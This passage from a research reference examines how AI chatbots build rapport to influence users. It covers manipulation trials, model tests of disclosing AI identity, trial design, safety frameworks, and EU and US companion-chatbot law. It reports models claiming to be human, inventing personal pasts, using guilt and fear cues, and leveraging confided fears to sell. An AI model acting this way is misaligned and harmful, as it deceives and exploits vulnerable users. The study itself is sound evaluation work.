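Human raters agreed well at the extremes of the scale, scoring 0.82 on a statistic similar to kappa, but their agreement was close to zero in the middle. Chen then tested whether more context would help two grading models agree about 84 replies from the middle of the scale. Their scores differed by 1.07 points on average when they saw only the reply, and by 1.06 when they saw the whole conversation.

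Chen's explanation is that the meaning of a middling reply depends on the user's life. "I'm here for you" is harmless to someone with a large family but may deepen the isolation of someone who has nobody. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were only 84 replies and both graders were models. If the explanation is right, a detector could reliably catch a chatbot that tells users to rely on it alone, but not one that encourages dependence gradually.

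Invented life stories are easier to judge, because a chatbot's claim to have had a childhood is false no matter who the user is. When simulated users described a personal experience and invited the model to share one of its own, one model made up a past for itself, including pets and a recent breakup, on about 40% of turns. A single instruction not to claim a past reduced the rate from 39% to 1%. Chen's data were not sufficient to determine whether such stories make users more dependent.

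### Admitting to being an AI

The plainest false claim of this kind is that the speaker is human, and romance-baiting relies on it. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers, most of them at AISI, then put the direct questions from these responses to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion. The grading model's judgments agreed closely with people's (kappa = 0.895).

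The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 13% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%. The speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27% among the models that had disclosed most often.

A fraudster would instruct the model to deny being an AI. Gressel and colleagues asked three models running their scam persona five direct questions, 20 times each, and none admitted to being an AI. Even without that instruction, seven of the eight flagship models tested in Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* claimed to be human when the task rewarded it.

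Honest models would not fully solve the problem either, because only 31% of the replies people suggested asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. People were especially unlikely to ask directly in dating scenarios, perhaps because the question would insult a real match. A companion app could also pass this test and still exploit the affection of its users, who already know they are talking to a machine.

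### What the scores leave out

All these tests measure how prone a model is to the behaviour, not whether the behaviour affects users. The same is true of counts of the eight manipulative cues that Google DeepMind researchers look for in transcripts. The model with the highest score may not be the one users become most attached to, since attachment in the month-long trial peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking.

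Most of the tests also use model-written text in place of real users, either as single prompts or as the user's side of a conversation. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a simulated user held five-turn conversations with each model.

Simulated users are more alike than real ones. Gausen and colleagues compared their collection of human questions with 100 machine-written ones, measuring how much the questions in each set differed in meaning. The average distance between two questions was 0.85 for the human set and 0.53 for the machine-written set. The wording of a question accounted for more of the variation in text models' answers (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), so a test with a narrow range of wordings could rank models in the wrong order.

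A simulated user also has no savings, relationships or sleep that a chatbot could affect. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user confided in the chatbot on a schedule, and the software rewrote each message up to 12 times until it was as personal as the schedule required. A real person might confide more because the chatbot was warm, or get bored and leave. Tests of this kind can't capture the part of rapport in which each party's behaviour changes the other's.

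### What a better detector would need

A detector would have to read the whole conversation, because the same message can mean different things depending on what came before it. Kwok and colleagues gave four models matched messages but varied how much the user had already confided. The replies differed measurably in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%). In one conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a student mentioned panic attacks and then spent several turns on practical matters. When the student later needed to find a document, the model wrote, "If searching starts another panic attack, stop, ground yourself". Without the earlier messages, a reader couldn't tell whether this remark was considerate or bizarre.

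Chen found that such effects can persist after their cause is removed. Chen used an instruction to make a model act as the user's main support, then removed the instruction and continued with neutral messages. On a 100-point index, the model's behaviour stayed about 60 points away from that of a copy that had begun by setting boundaries. A test that starts every conversation afresh would miss this. The effect levelled off after about six turns, so evaluators might not need to simulate months of conversation to find it, although Chen tested only small models.

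The detector would then have to connect the earlier closeness to a later request. Some connections are visible in the text. In the invented example, the chatbot used a fear the woman had confided three days earlier to introduce a financial service. A chatbot might also appeal to the relationship itself, ask for secrecy or discourage the user from checking with anyone else. The request would be more suspicious if the chatbot's operator stood to gain from it.

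Evaluators with access to the model could also run an experiment. They would copy the conversation up to just before the request, replace the personal exchanges in one copy with equally long ones about cooking, and have the model continue each version many times. If it pushed the investment more often or harder after the personal version, closeness would be affecting its requests. Chen and Kwok and colleagues already use similar methods to study tone. The experiment would reveal a model that makes such requests only to people who trust it, but it would not show whether the woman would have agreed.

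Sometimes the transcript doesn't include the request. If a person takes over from the model before the request, as in the scam compounds, the company that provides the model might see only three weeks of pleasant conversation. It would have to look across the customer's whole account, where hundreds of near-identical courtships would reveal much more than any one of them.

### Sparing ordinary kindness

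Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because manipulation is much rarer than kindness. For example, a chatbot that comforts a bereaved man for a month and then recommends a paid counsellor follows the same pattern as a fraudster who builds trust before asking for money.

As an illustration, suppose an app has a million users and its chatbot is manipulating 100 of them. A detector reads each user's history for the month and catches 90 of the 100. The table shows how many of its flags would be right at different false-alarm rates.

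| Harmless histories wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Even with a detector that clears 99% of harmless conversations, only about one flag in 112 would be correct here. If the app responded to each flag by making the chatbot colder, it would withdraw comfort from nearly 10,000 people to protect 90. False alarms would do less harm if the response were gentler, such as showing the user who profits from a recommendation.

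It would also be hard to prove that a detector was good enough. To be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one harmless history in 10,000, its developers would need to test it on about 30,000 of them without a false alarm. Gressel and colleagues' 250 ordinary chats were enough to expose a bad filter, but far too few to confirm an error rate that low. Real histories of that length are also among the most private records a company holds.

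The detector's flags are more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If one in ten of the histories under review involved manipulation, about 91% of those flagged by the detector with a 1-in-100 false-alarm rate would be real cases. A fraud team could therefore use it on accounts that victims had reported, even though it would be useless for screening everyone.

Evaluators testing a model before release have an easier job, because no real user suffers if they misjudge a conversation. They can generate thousands of conversations, then read all the flagged ones and a sample of the rest to correct for flagging errors. They can then compare the corrected rate of rapport-based influence with an earlier model's.

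## Measuring what rapport adds in human trials

To measure a model's efficacy, researchers have to let people talk to it and then see what those people believe and do. A team at Google DeepMind measured both efficacy and propensity in an evaluation published in March 2026. The evaluation did not isolate rapport, but a trial that did could reuse many of its methods.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

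Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported a policy, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

About a third of the participants then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour the risky fund. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and to pursue the same kind of goal with the other half without deceiving anyone or inventing facts.

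Participants then gave their opinion again. They could also donate some of their bonus pay to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds or give it up for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. The table gives the share of participants who spent bonus pay and, among those who began on the opposite side, the share who changed sides.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
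|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: spent money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: spent money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as an odds ratio. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative version and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. In the group given the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini did no better than the cards.

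Gemini was much better than the cards at changing minds about investments, but in policy and health it had no detectable effect on spending. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so a developer can't assume that a model with little effect in one country is safe everywhere.

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when they had told it to manipulate and in 8.8% when they had not. With simulated users the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, so relying on simulations would have overstated how often Gemini used these cues with people.

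The manipulative version used cues more than three times as often as the other version but did not change detectably more minds about policy. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while those that disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. The researchers didn't randomise individual cues, so Gemini may have resorted to guilt when someone was already resisting. The grading model also matched people's labels only 57% of the time on difficult examples, and such errors would make any real link look weaker. Still, a developer who halved a model's cue rate could not assume that its influence had halved.

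The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging outsiders, casting doubt on the user's surroundings, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. None of them is rapport, flattery or claimed affection, so a chatbot that only praised the user and professed love would have scored zero. Each person had only one conversation, and the researchers list companionship and romance among the settings they did not test.

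Comparing Gemini with the cards doesn't isolate the effect of rapport either. Besides building rapport, Gemini could answer questions, supply more facts and respond to objections, so its advantage over the cards combines the effects of all four.

### Why liking is a poor clue

A correlation between how much people liked the chatbot and whether they complied may not show how much rapport contributed. Participants rated Gemini after they had given their final opinion and decided about the money, and people have a reason to think better of a chatbot if they have just taken its advice than if they have rejected it. The same problem applies to the health results, which seem to suggest that rapport matters because people enjoyed those conversations least and Gemini had the least influence there.

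Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the ratings in their donation experiment. They told the AI to use a single fundraising strategy, yet people rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies they were asked about. Its lead on the assigned strategy was only the third largest.

Asking about rapport before making the request ensures that rapport is measured before compliance. Researchers can then use mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Suppose they randomly assign people to a warm or a cold chatbot, and the warm one raises rapport by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who had the same chatbot, each extra point of rapport goes with half a percentage point more compliance. Researchers multiply the two figures and attribute 5 percentage points of compliance to rapport.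 If the warm chatbot raised compliance by 8 percentage points overall, the other 3 must have come about in some other way.

This calculation assumes that nothing else makes the same people both feel more rapport and comply more. The researchers randomised the chatbot but not the rapport that each person felt towards it, so the assumption could easily be false. For example, half the participants might be agreeable people who rate rapport at 70 and comply 40% of the time, while the rest rate it at 50 and comply 20% of the time. Even if rapport had no effect on anyone, each extra point of rapport would go with one more percentage point of compliance. If a warm chatbot then raised everyone's rapport by 10 points without changing compliance, the analysis would wrongly attribute a 10-percentage-point rise in compliance to rapport and an equal fall to some other effect of warmth.

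Researchers can adjust for agreeableness if they measure it, but not for traits they haven't thought of. The warm chatbot may also agree with people more often, which could raise both rapport and compliance.

### Changing the rapport itself

A trial can avoid this assumption by randomising how much the chatbot does to build rapport, then making the same request of every participant. The designs below are this reference's own suggestions, except where a study is named.

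Researchers already know several ways to vary rapport. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), people felt more rapport with a robot that made small talk than with one that kept to the task. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week study, gave ChatGPT's voice mode either a spirited, empathetic personality or a formal one. But the instructions for the formal voice also asked for clear, informative answers, and those for the empathetic voice did not. If the formal voice had persuaded more people, that difference in instructions might have been the reason, rather than the difference in warmth. A pilot should therefore check that the warm and cold versions give equally good information and agree with users equally often.

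The request should be identical for everyone and hard to mistake for part of the study. *A Matter of Height* (2025), an experiment on whether a robot's height affects compliance, has a good example. After researchers told participants that the experiment was over, and while the participants waited for their credits, a robot came in with a tablet and invited them to fill in a 300-question survey. The researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer, which captures differences that a yes-or-no measure would miss.

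The weekly donation task in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the month-long trial that varied the AI's warmth, comes close to the full design. However, people discussed the donation with the AI, so the warm and cold versions may also have given different reasons. Using the same fixed wording for the request in both versions would remove that difference.

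Warmth could also raise compliance by putting people in a good mood or making them trust AI in general. To separate these effects from the relationship, researchers could have the request come from the familiar chatbot for half of each group and from a new one for the other half. Invented results might look like this:

| Earlier conversations | Familiar chatbot asks | New chatbot asks |
|---|---|---|
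| Warm | 30% comply | 22% comply |
| Cold | 20% comply | 20% comply |

Here warmth adds 10 points when the familiar chatbot asks and 2 when a stranger does, so 8 of the 10 points depend on who is asking. Another group could get the request from a new chatbot that uses the familiar one's name, which would imitate the handover to senior staff in the scam compounds.

If the chatbot argues for its request in a free conversation, researchers also need to hold claim density equal, because facts persuade people whether or not they like the speaker. Telling a model how much to say isn't enough. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted one AI to write messages as short as the debaters', but its messages came out longer or shorter than instructed, so they reset the target every day. If the goal was an average of 51 words and the average was 57 halfway through the trial, the target for the rest would be (51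 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words. The same correction could keep the number of claims equal in warm and cold conversations.

But equalising the number of claims would remove one of rapport's possible effects, since people may listen longer to a chatbot they like and so hear more arguments. A trial could fix the number of claims for some participants and let it vary for others. The difference in rapport's effect between the two groups would show how much of its influence comes from people hearing more arguments.

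Finally, a trial could vary whether the chatbot's request is cheap or expensive, and whether it serves the user or only the operator. If warmth made people more willing to book a free health check but no more willing to buy an overpriced supplement, it would be helping them act in their own interests, as a good doctor's manner does. If it increased their willingness to do both equally, they would be following the chatbot without regard to those interests.

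It isn't always obvious whose interest a purchase serves, so *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) let participants judge for themselves. A chatbot promoted sponsored products, and participants chose a product and decided whether to keep it or take cash. The researchers then revealed which products were sponsored and let participants change that decision. Counting these reversals gives researchers a way to measure the results of the disclosure test from the start of this reference. A rapport trial would compare how many people reversed their decision after talking to a warm chatbot and after talking to a cold one.

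### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 20% of people comply with a cold chatbot, and researchers want to detect a rise to 30% with a warm one. They usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting one that does. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is

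(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last row of the table is for the invented results above, where researchers want to confirm that warmth adds 8 points more when the familiar chatbot asks.

| Effect to detect | People per group | Groups | Total |
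|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 2 | 580 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 2 | 2,180 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 | 2 | 13,000 |
| 8 points more from the familiar chatbot | 860 | 4 | 3,440 |

Trials with several hundred people are practical. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people in each of three groups for their five-day trial of personalised chatbots. They paid $20 an hour for sessions that averaged 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus for finishing, so five days cost about $47 a person. At that rate, paying participants would cost about $27,000 for the smallest trial in the table and over $600,000 for the largest.

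A 2-point effect might matter to a company with a hundred million users, but few academic groups could afford a trial large enough to detect it. Researchers who find no effect in a small trial should therefore report how large an effect they could have missed.

### Occasions and effects

A trial in which each participant gets one request measures the effect of a single request. In ordinary use, a chatbot's total influence also depends on how often it gets to make requests, and is roughly the number of requests multiplied by their average effect.

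Suppose a hypothetical companion app has a million users and offers a paid extra in every conversation. With a cold version, each user has five conversations a week, and 1% of the offers succeed. With a warm version, each user has ten conversations a week, and 1.5% of the offers succeed.

| Version | Conversations per user | Offers accepted | Sales per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5 | 1% | 50,000 |
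| More contact only | 10 | 1% | 100,000 |
| More effect only | 5 | 1.5% | 75,000 |
| Warm | 10 | 1.5% | 150,000 |

Warmth triples sales in this example, but a trial with one request per person would detect only the rise from 1% to 1.5%. If people came back twice as often but were no easier to persuade, the trial would find no effect, even though sales had doubled. A trial can also overstate the effect, as became clear in the eight-week trial of covert argument, where most conversations gave the assistant no opening.

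Velez and colleagues, who ran that trial, conclude that evaluations should measure how often persuasive messages reach people as well as how persuasive they are. They split that frequency into how often an opening comes up and how often the chatbot uses it. On their platform, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A chatbot trying to sell investments would get many more openings than one trying to change users' views on abortion. Rapport might widen the gap, since people may bring money worries to a chatbot they feel close to.

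Most long trials can't measure whether rapport makes people return to a chatbot more often, because they pay participants to use it on a fixed schedule. A trial could instead pay participants for the first two weeks, then let them use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked for another month without pay. Researchers would log how often participants returned, how often the chatbot made a request and how often participants agreed.

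The multiplication works better for sales than for beliefs. A user can buy something every week, but once a chatbot has persuaded them to support a policy, further arguments can change little. People may also tire of repeated requests, so a trial would need to check whether the tenth request works as well as the first.

### Standing in for harm

Researchers must not cause the harms that matter most, such as the loss of someone's savings. Akbulut and colleagues say that an experiment on people can't justify real harm, and they debriefed every participant with a video and a compulsory quiz to make sure nobody left believing in the invented supplements.

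Deception also raises the question of consent. Jones and colleagues allowed their advisers to lie, and according to the AI's instructions, participants had signed a waiver acknowledging this. Such a warning is fair to participants, but it may make them more suspicious than people who use a chatbot at home. Researchers could instead ask participants to consent to a study whose aims might not all be disclosed, without saying that the chatbot might lie.

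In trials of rapport, the attachment itself may distress people, even if the request is harmless. In the month-long trial, participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, and the researchers explained the trial's aims and offered resources at the end. Participants used the button only to report technical problems. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people before their five-day trial. They found that the AI sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions.

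Researchers therefore need a harmless action that resembles a harmful one. The five-day trial ended with a task in which the AI suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so anyone who accepted an impossible suggestion was following bad advice at their own expense. To study whether rapport could sway employees who guard an AI system, researchers could give each participant a code, tell them they would lose £2 if they revealed it, and have the chatbot ask for it.

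Trials with small stakes are limited evidence about how rapport affects people who could lose far more. Offering different participants a £1, £5 or £20 loss would at least show whether rapport's effect grows or shrinks as the loss increases. If the effect had vanished by £20, that would be some reassurance that rapport wouldn't persuade people to risk their life savings, though people who have known a chatbot for years might behave differently.

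A good stand-in should also leave people's normal defences in place. In the DeepMind policy experiments, participants could not leave the browser window, because they might have looked up the campaign groups and found that they didn't exist. This restriction would be a serious flaw in a trial of rapport, because rapport may work partly by making people less inclined to check. Researchers could put up a simple website for the invented product, with a clear warning on it, and count how many people in each group visited it.

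### Dropouts and follow-up

People may abandon a cold chatbot sooner than a warm one. The groups would then no longer be comparable, because those who finish with the cold chatbot may be unusually patient or keen. The month-long trial avoided this problem, as 91% of participants finished and the rate did not differ between versions. Uneven dropout might still occur in a trial with less generous pay.

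Hackenburg and colleagues lost slightly more people from some groups than others, so they checked their results with Lee bounds, which remove people from the group that kept more of them until both have kept the same share. Suppose a warm chatbot and a cold one are each assigned 300 people. The warm group keeps 270, of whom 81 comply (30%), and the cold group keeps 240, of whom 48 comply (20%). Removing 30 people who complied from the warm group lowers its rate to 21% (51 of 240), while removing 30 who refused raises it to 34% (81 of 240). The true effect, for people who would have stayed with either chatbot, could be anywhere from 1 to 14 percentage points. The method assumes that warmth never drives anyone away, which isn't certain, since some people find it off-putting.

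Researchers could also count everyone who left as not complying, which gives compliance rates of 27% for the warm group and 16% for the cold one. The 11-point difference measures a different effect, because it also reflects that warmth kept more people around to hear the request.

Results can also depend on when they are measured. The persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded months later. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, found that an index of how far people had moved towards the chatbot's moral judgments rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The index for a neutral chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The gap between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, so the study is better evidence that the change lasted than that it grew.

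Participants who go a month without contact with a chatbot before a follow-up resemble people who have stopped using it. Most users of a companion app would have kept talking to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or compound a chatbot's influence. A trial could let half the participants keep their chatbot after it makes a request, with the chatbot instructed never to mention the request again, and take it away from the rest. If the request was to start a small monthly payment, researchers could compare how quickly each group cancelled.

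## Setting limits: safety thresholds, product rules and law

Trial results help limit a capability only when the developer has chosen a measured level in advance and committed to a response if a model reaches it. For example, if a companion model persuades more than 10% of trial participants to give up a code worth £20, the developer might commit to delaying its release until changes bring the figure down. Developers often also set a lower warning level, because a model just under the limit in one test could be over it by the next.

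### Thresholds for manipulation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) says a model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and does not define it numerically.

If a model sets off the warning, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. Before releasing a model that has reached the critical level, Google commits to writing a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must then approve the release. When judging the risk, Google may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since Google's own release would then add little danger. This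 is reasonable for one company, but if every developer did the same, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

The definition covers change "over the course of interactions", which could include months of companionship. Google DeepMind (2026) linked this level to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, but these did not test repeated contact or rapport. The level belongs to the framework's section on misuse by outsiders, such as criminals. Another section covers models with aims of their own. It deals with whether they can get round oversight and doesn't mention winning people's affection.

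OpenAI has dropped its persuasion threshold. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a model counted as a medium risk if it wrote about as persuasively as people typically do. Recent models had reached that level by April 2025, when OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion specifically, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives risk ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement.

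One critic objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks OpenAI meant to keep researching. The objection is stronger now that AI has beaten champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a general persuasion score would mostly have reflected how a model uses information rather than rapport.

Anthropic left persuasion out of the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it did not yet understand this capability well enough to make commitments about it. In its system cards, Anthropic reports how models behave in long simulated conversations, including whether they flatter users or encourage delusions. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This resembles the disclosure test described at the start, but it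 is a principle for training a model, with no pass mark.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. It mentions influence through multi-turn conversations, particularly when people can't detect it. Signatories set their own risk levels, but they must not go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed, so OpenAI still has to assess manipulation in Europe.

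| Document | Threshold for manipulation | Closest test of rapport | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | One exploratory level | Trials with people, one conversation each | Safeguards, safety case and approval before release |
| OpenAI's framework | None since April 2025 | Simulated users, outside the framework | No fixed response |
| Anthropic's policy and system cards | None in the 2024 policy | Simulated users in long conversations | No fixed response |
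| EU code of practice | Each signatory sets its own | Left to the signatory | No release until the risk is acceptable |

Nothing in the table requires a developer to test whether weeks of contact make people more willing to do what a model asks.

### Testing for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, and said that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations, up from 50% for the previous version.

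Those tests evaluated a reply within a fixed dialogue. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026, OpenAI introduced simulated users whose messages depend on what the model writes. This is a better test of rapport, because a clingy reply can lead the simulated user to confide more, and the model can then encourage or discourage dependence in its next reply.

The 97% result is evidence that training can change a model's behaviour quickly, but it doesn't show that users became less dependent. OpenAI decided what counted as a good response, and no real users took part. Emotional reliance also isn't one of the framework's risk categories, so a poor score doesn't trigger the safeguards that a high cybersecurity rating does.

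### Rules for a chatbot's behaviour

Developers can't remove a model's ability to build rapport without also making it worse as a tutor or a source of comfort. They can more easily forbid particular uses of rapport, as some new American laws do for children.

A ban on making users feel guilty for saying goodbye is among the easiest rules to check, because an auditor can repeat the farewell study and count the replies that use guilt. One app already had none, so the rule is workable. But the ban would miss the most effective reply, which hints that the chatbot has more to say. A better rule would forbid any attempt to delay a user who has said goodbye, unless the user seems to be in danger.

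Developers could also stop chatbots from claiming to suffer. Chen found that a single instruction almost eliminated invented life stories, and an instruction against pleading might also work. A total ban on the subject would stop a chatbot from answering an honest question about whether it feels anything, which nobody can yet settle. A narrower rule would forbid chatbots from using their supposed feelings as a reason for the user to stay, pay or keep a secret.

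Gausen and colleagues found that a one-line instruction can make a model hide that it is an AI, so a rule against models denying this has to bind the businesses that build on a model as well as its developer. Even a strict rule would not stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Warnings from banks and police may do more to prevent fraud.

Many of the laws rely on notices that the user is talking to a machine. The usual objection is that users already know this. Participants in the month-long trial knew they were using an AI and still became sadder at parting from it, so knowing evidently doesn't prevent attachment. A notice can help someone who has been misled, but the one in Thongbue Wongbandue's chat failed. A rule that stopped the character from claiming to be real would have protected him better than a second notice. For most adults, a more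 useful notice would disclose something they don't know, such as the commission the app's maker earns on what the chatbot has just recommended.

Break reminders and time limits have a similar weakness. People in the month-long trial became attached while using the chatbot for far less than the two hours a day that California will allow children by default. Such a limit may protect sleep and homework, but it probably won't prevent attachment. Judging by the same trial, turning off memory may not prevent it either, but it would make it harder for a chatbot to bring up something the user once confided when asking for money.

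A rule separating companionship from selling would bar the companion from mentioning purchases. Any offer would appear on an ordinary page with a price and a cancel button, written without access to what the user had confided. If liking mainly makes people more willing to do favours, as the experiments on compliance suggest, users would no longer be asked to buy as a favour to the companion, but they could still take comfort from it. No trial has tested such a rule. It would also be hard to apply to a subscription, because the companionship is what the user is buying. The rule might not have helped the woman who paid for more messages to make up with her AI boyfriend, since she may have seen only an ordinary payment page.

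### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban concerns techniques that work below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Such a technique is banned only if it seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour if the system had that effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

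A chatbot that befriended someone for a month and then steered their savings into a fake trading platform would probably meet every condition. A companion that coaxed people into a $20 subscription might not, because the harm to each person is small, although the Act allows for harm that builds up over time. The condition about decisions resembles the definition of rapport-based influence and is just as hard to prove for one person. A trial could show that a warm version of an app makes 8% more people pay, but not which of the people who paid would have done so anyway.

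Article 5 also bans AI that causes such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on the list, though a lonely person might qualify because of their age or poverty. A separate article requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

In the best-known European penalty against a companion app, Italy's regulator fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025 for breaking data protection law. One reason was that the app did not check users' ages, a failure that is much easier to prove than manipulation.

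### American law

Two state laws on companion chatbots are in force, and two stricter ones will follow in 2027.

| Law | Main duties begin | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Notice that the companion is an AI, at the start and every three hours; a protocol for users at risk of suicide | State attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Notice if a reasonable person could be misled; a suicide protocol; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Anyone injured can sue; at least $1,000 per violation |
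| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | No "unsafe" companion features for minors | State attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 | Limits on memory, time, claimed feelings and selling for children; risk assessments | Public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation; harmed children can sue |

Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* sets out the notices that Article 47 requires for all users, including adults. California's SB 243 does not require a notice for adults who could not reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Neither law stops a chatbot from pleading with an adult not to leave, as long as any required notices appear.

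The two new laws deal with the relationship itself. The first, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve banned features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them, flatter them, make emotional appeals or encourage secrecy. It also may not use personal information that the minor revealed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. If the invented woman who confided her fear of poverty had been 17, the law would have barred the chatbot from using that fear three days later to introduce a financial service.

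California's new law overlaps with New York's but addresses selling more directly. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from asking a child for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" or discouraging the child from taking breaks. It also forbids using personal information from the chat to target adverts at a child. Only a parent can turn on long-term memory or lift the default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day.

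Both states' laws protect some adults, because a company that hasn't checked a user's age must generally treat that user as a child. Adults who pass the check lose the new protections. That excludes the typical victim of romance fraud and nearly everyone who took part in the trials described above.

SB 1119 also has two weaknesses. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from January 2027, but the replacements don't start until July. It requires independent audits from 2029, but until 2032 it exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, which probably includes most companies that make only companion apps.

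So far, the states' largest actions have relied on older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The same month, 40 attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's parent company. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. A buyer might also acquire and use users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships.

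The federal government has done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and make money from companion chatbots. The orders gather information and don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. The House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four bills, also concerning children, that cover chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

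### Vague standards

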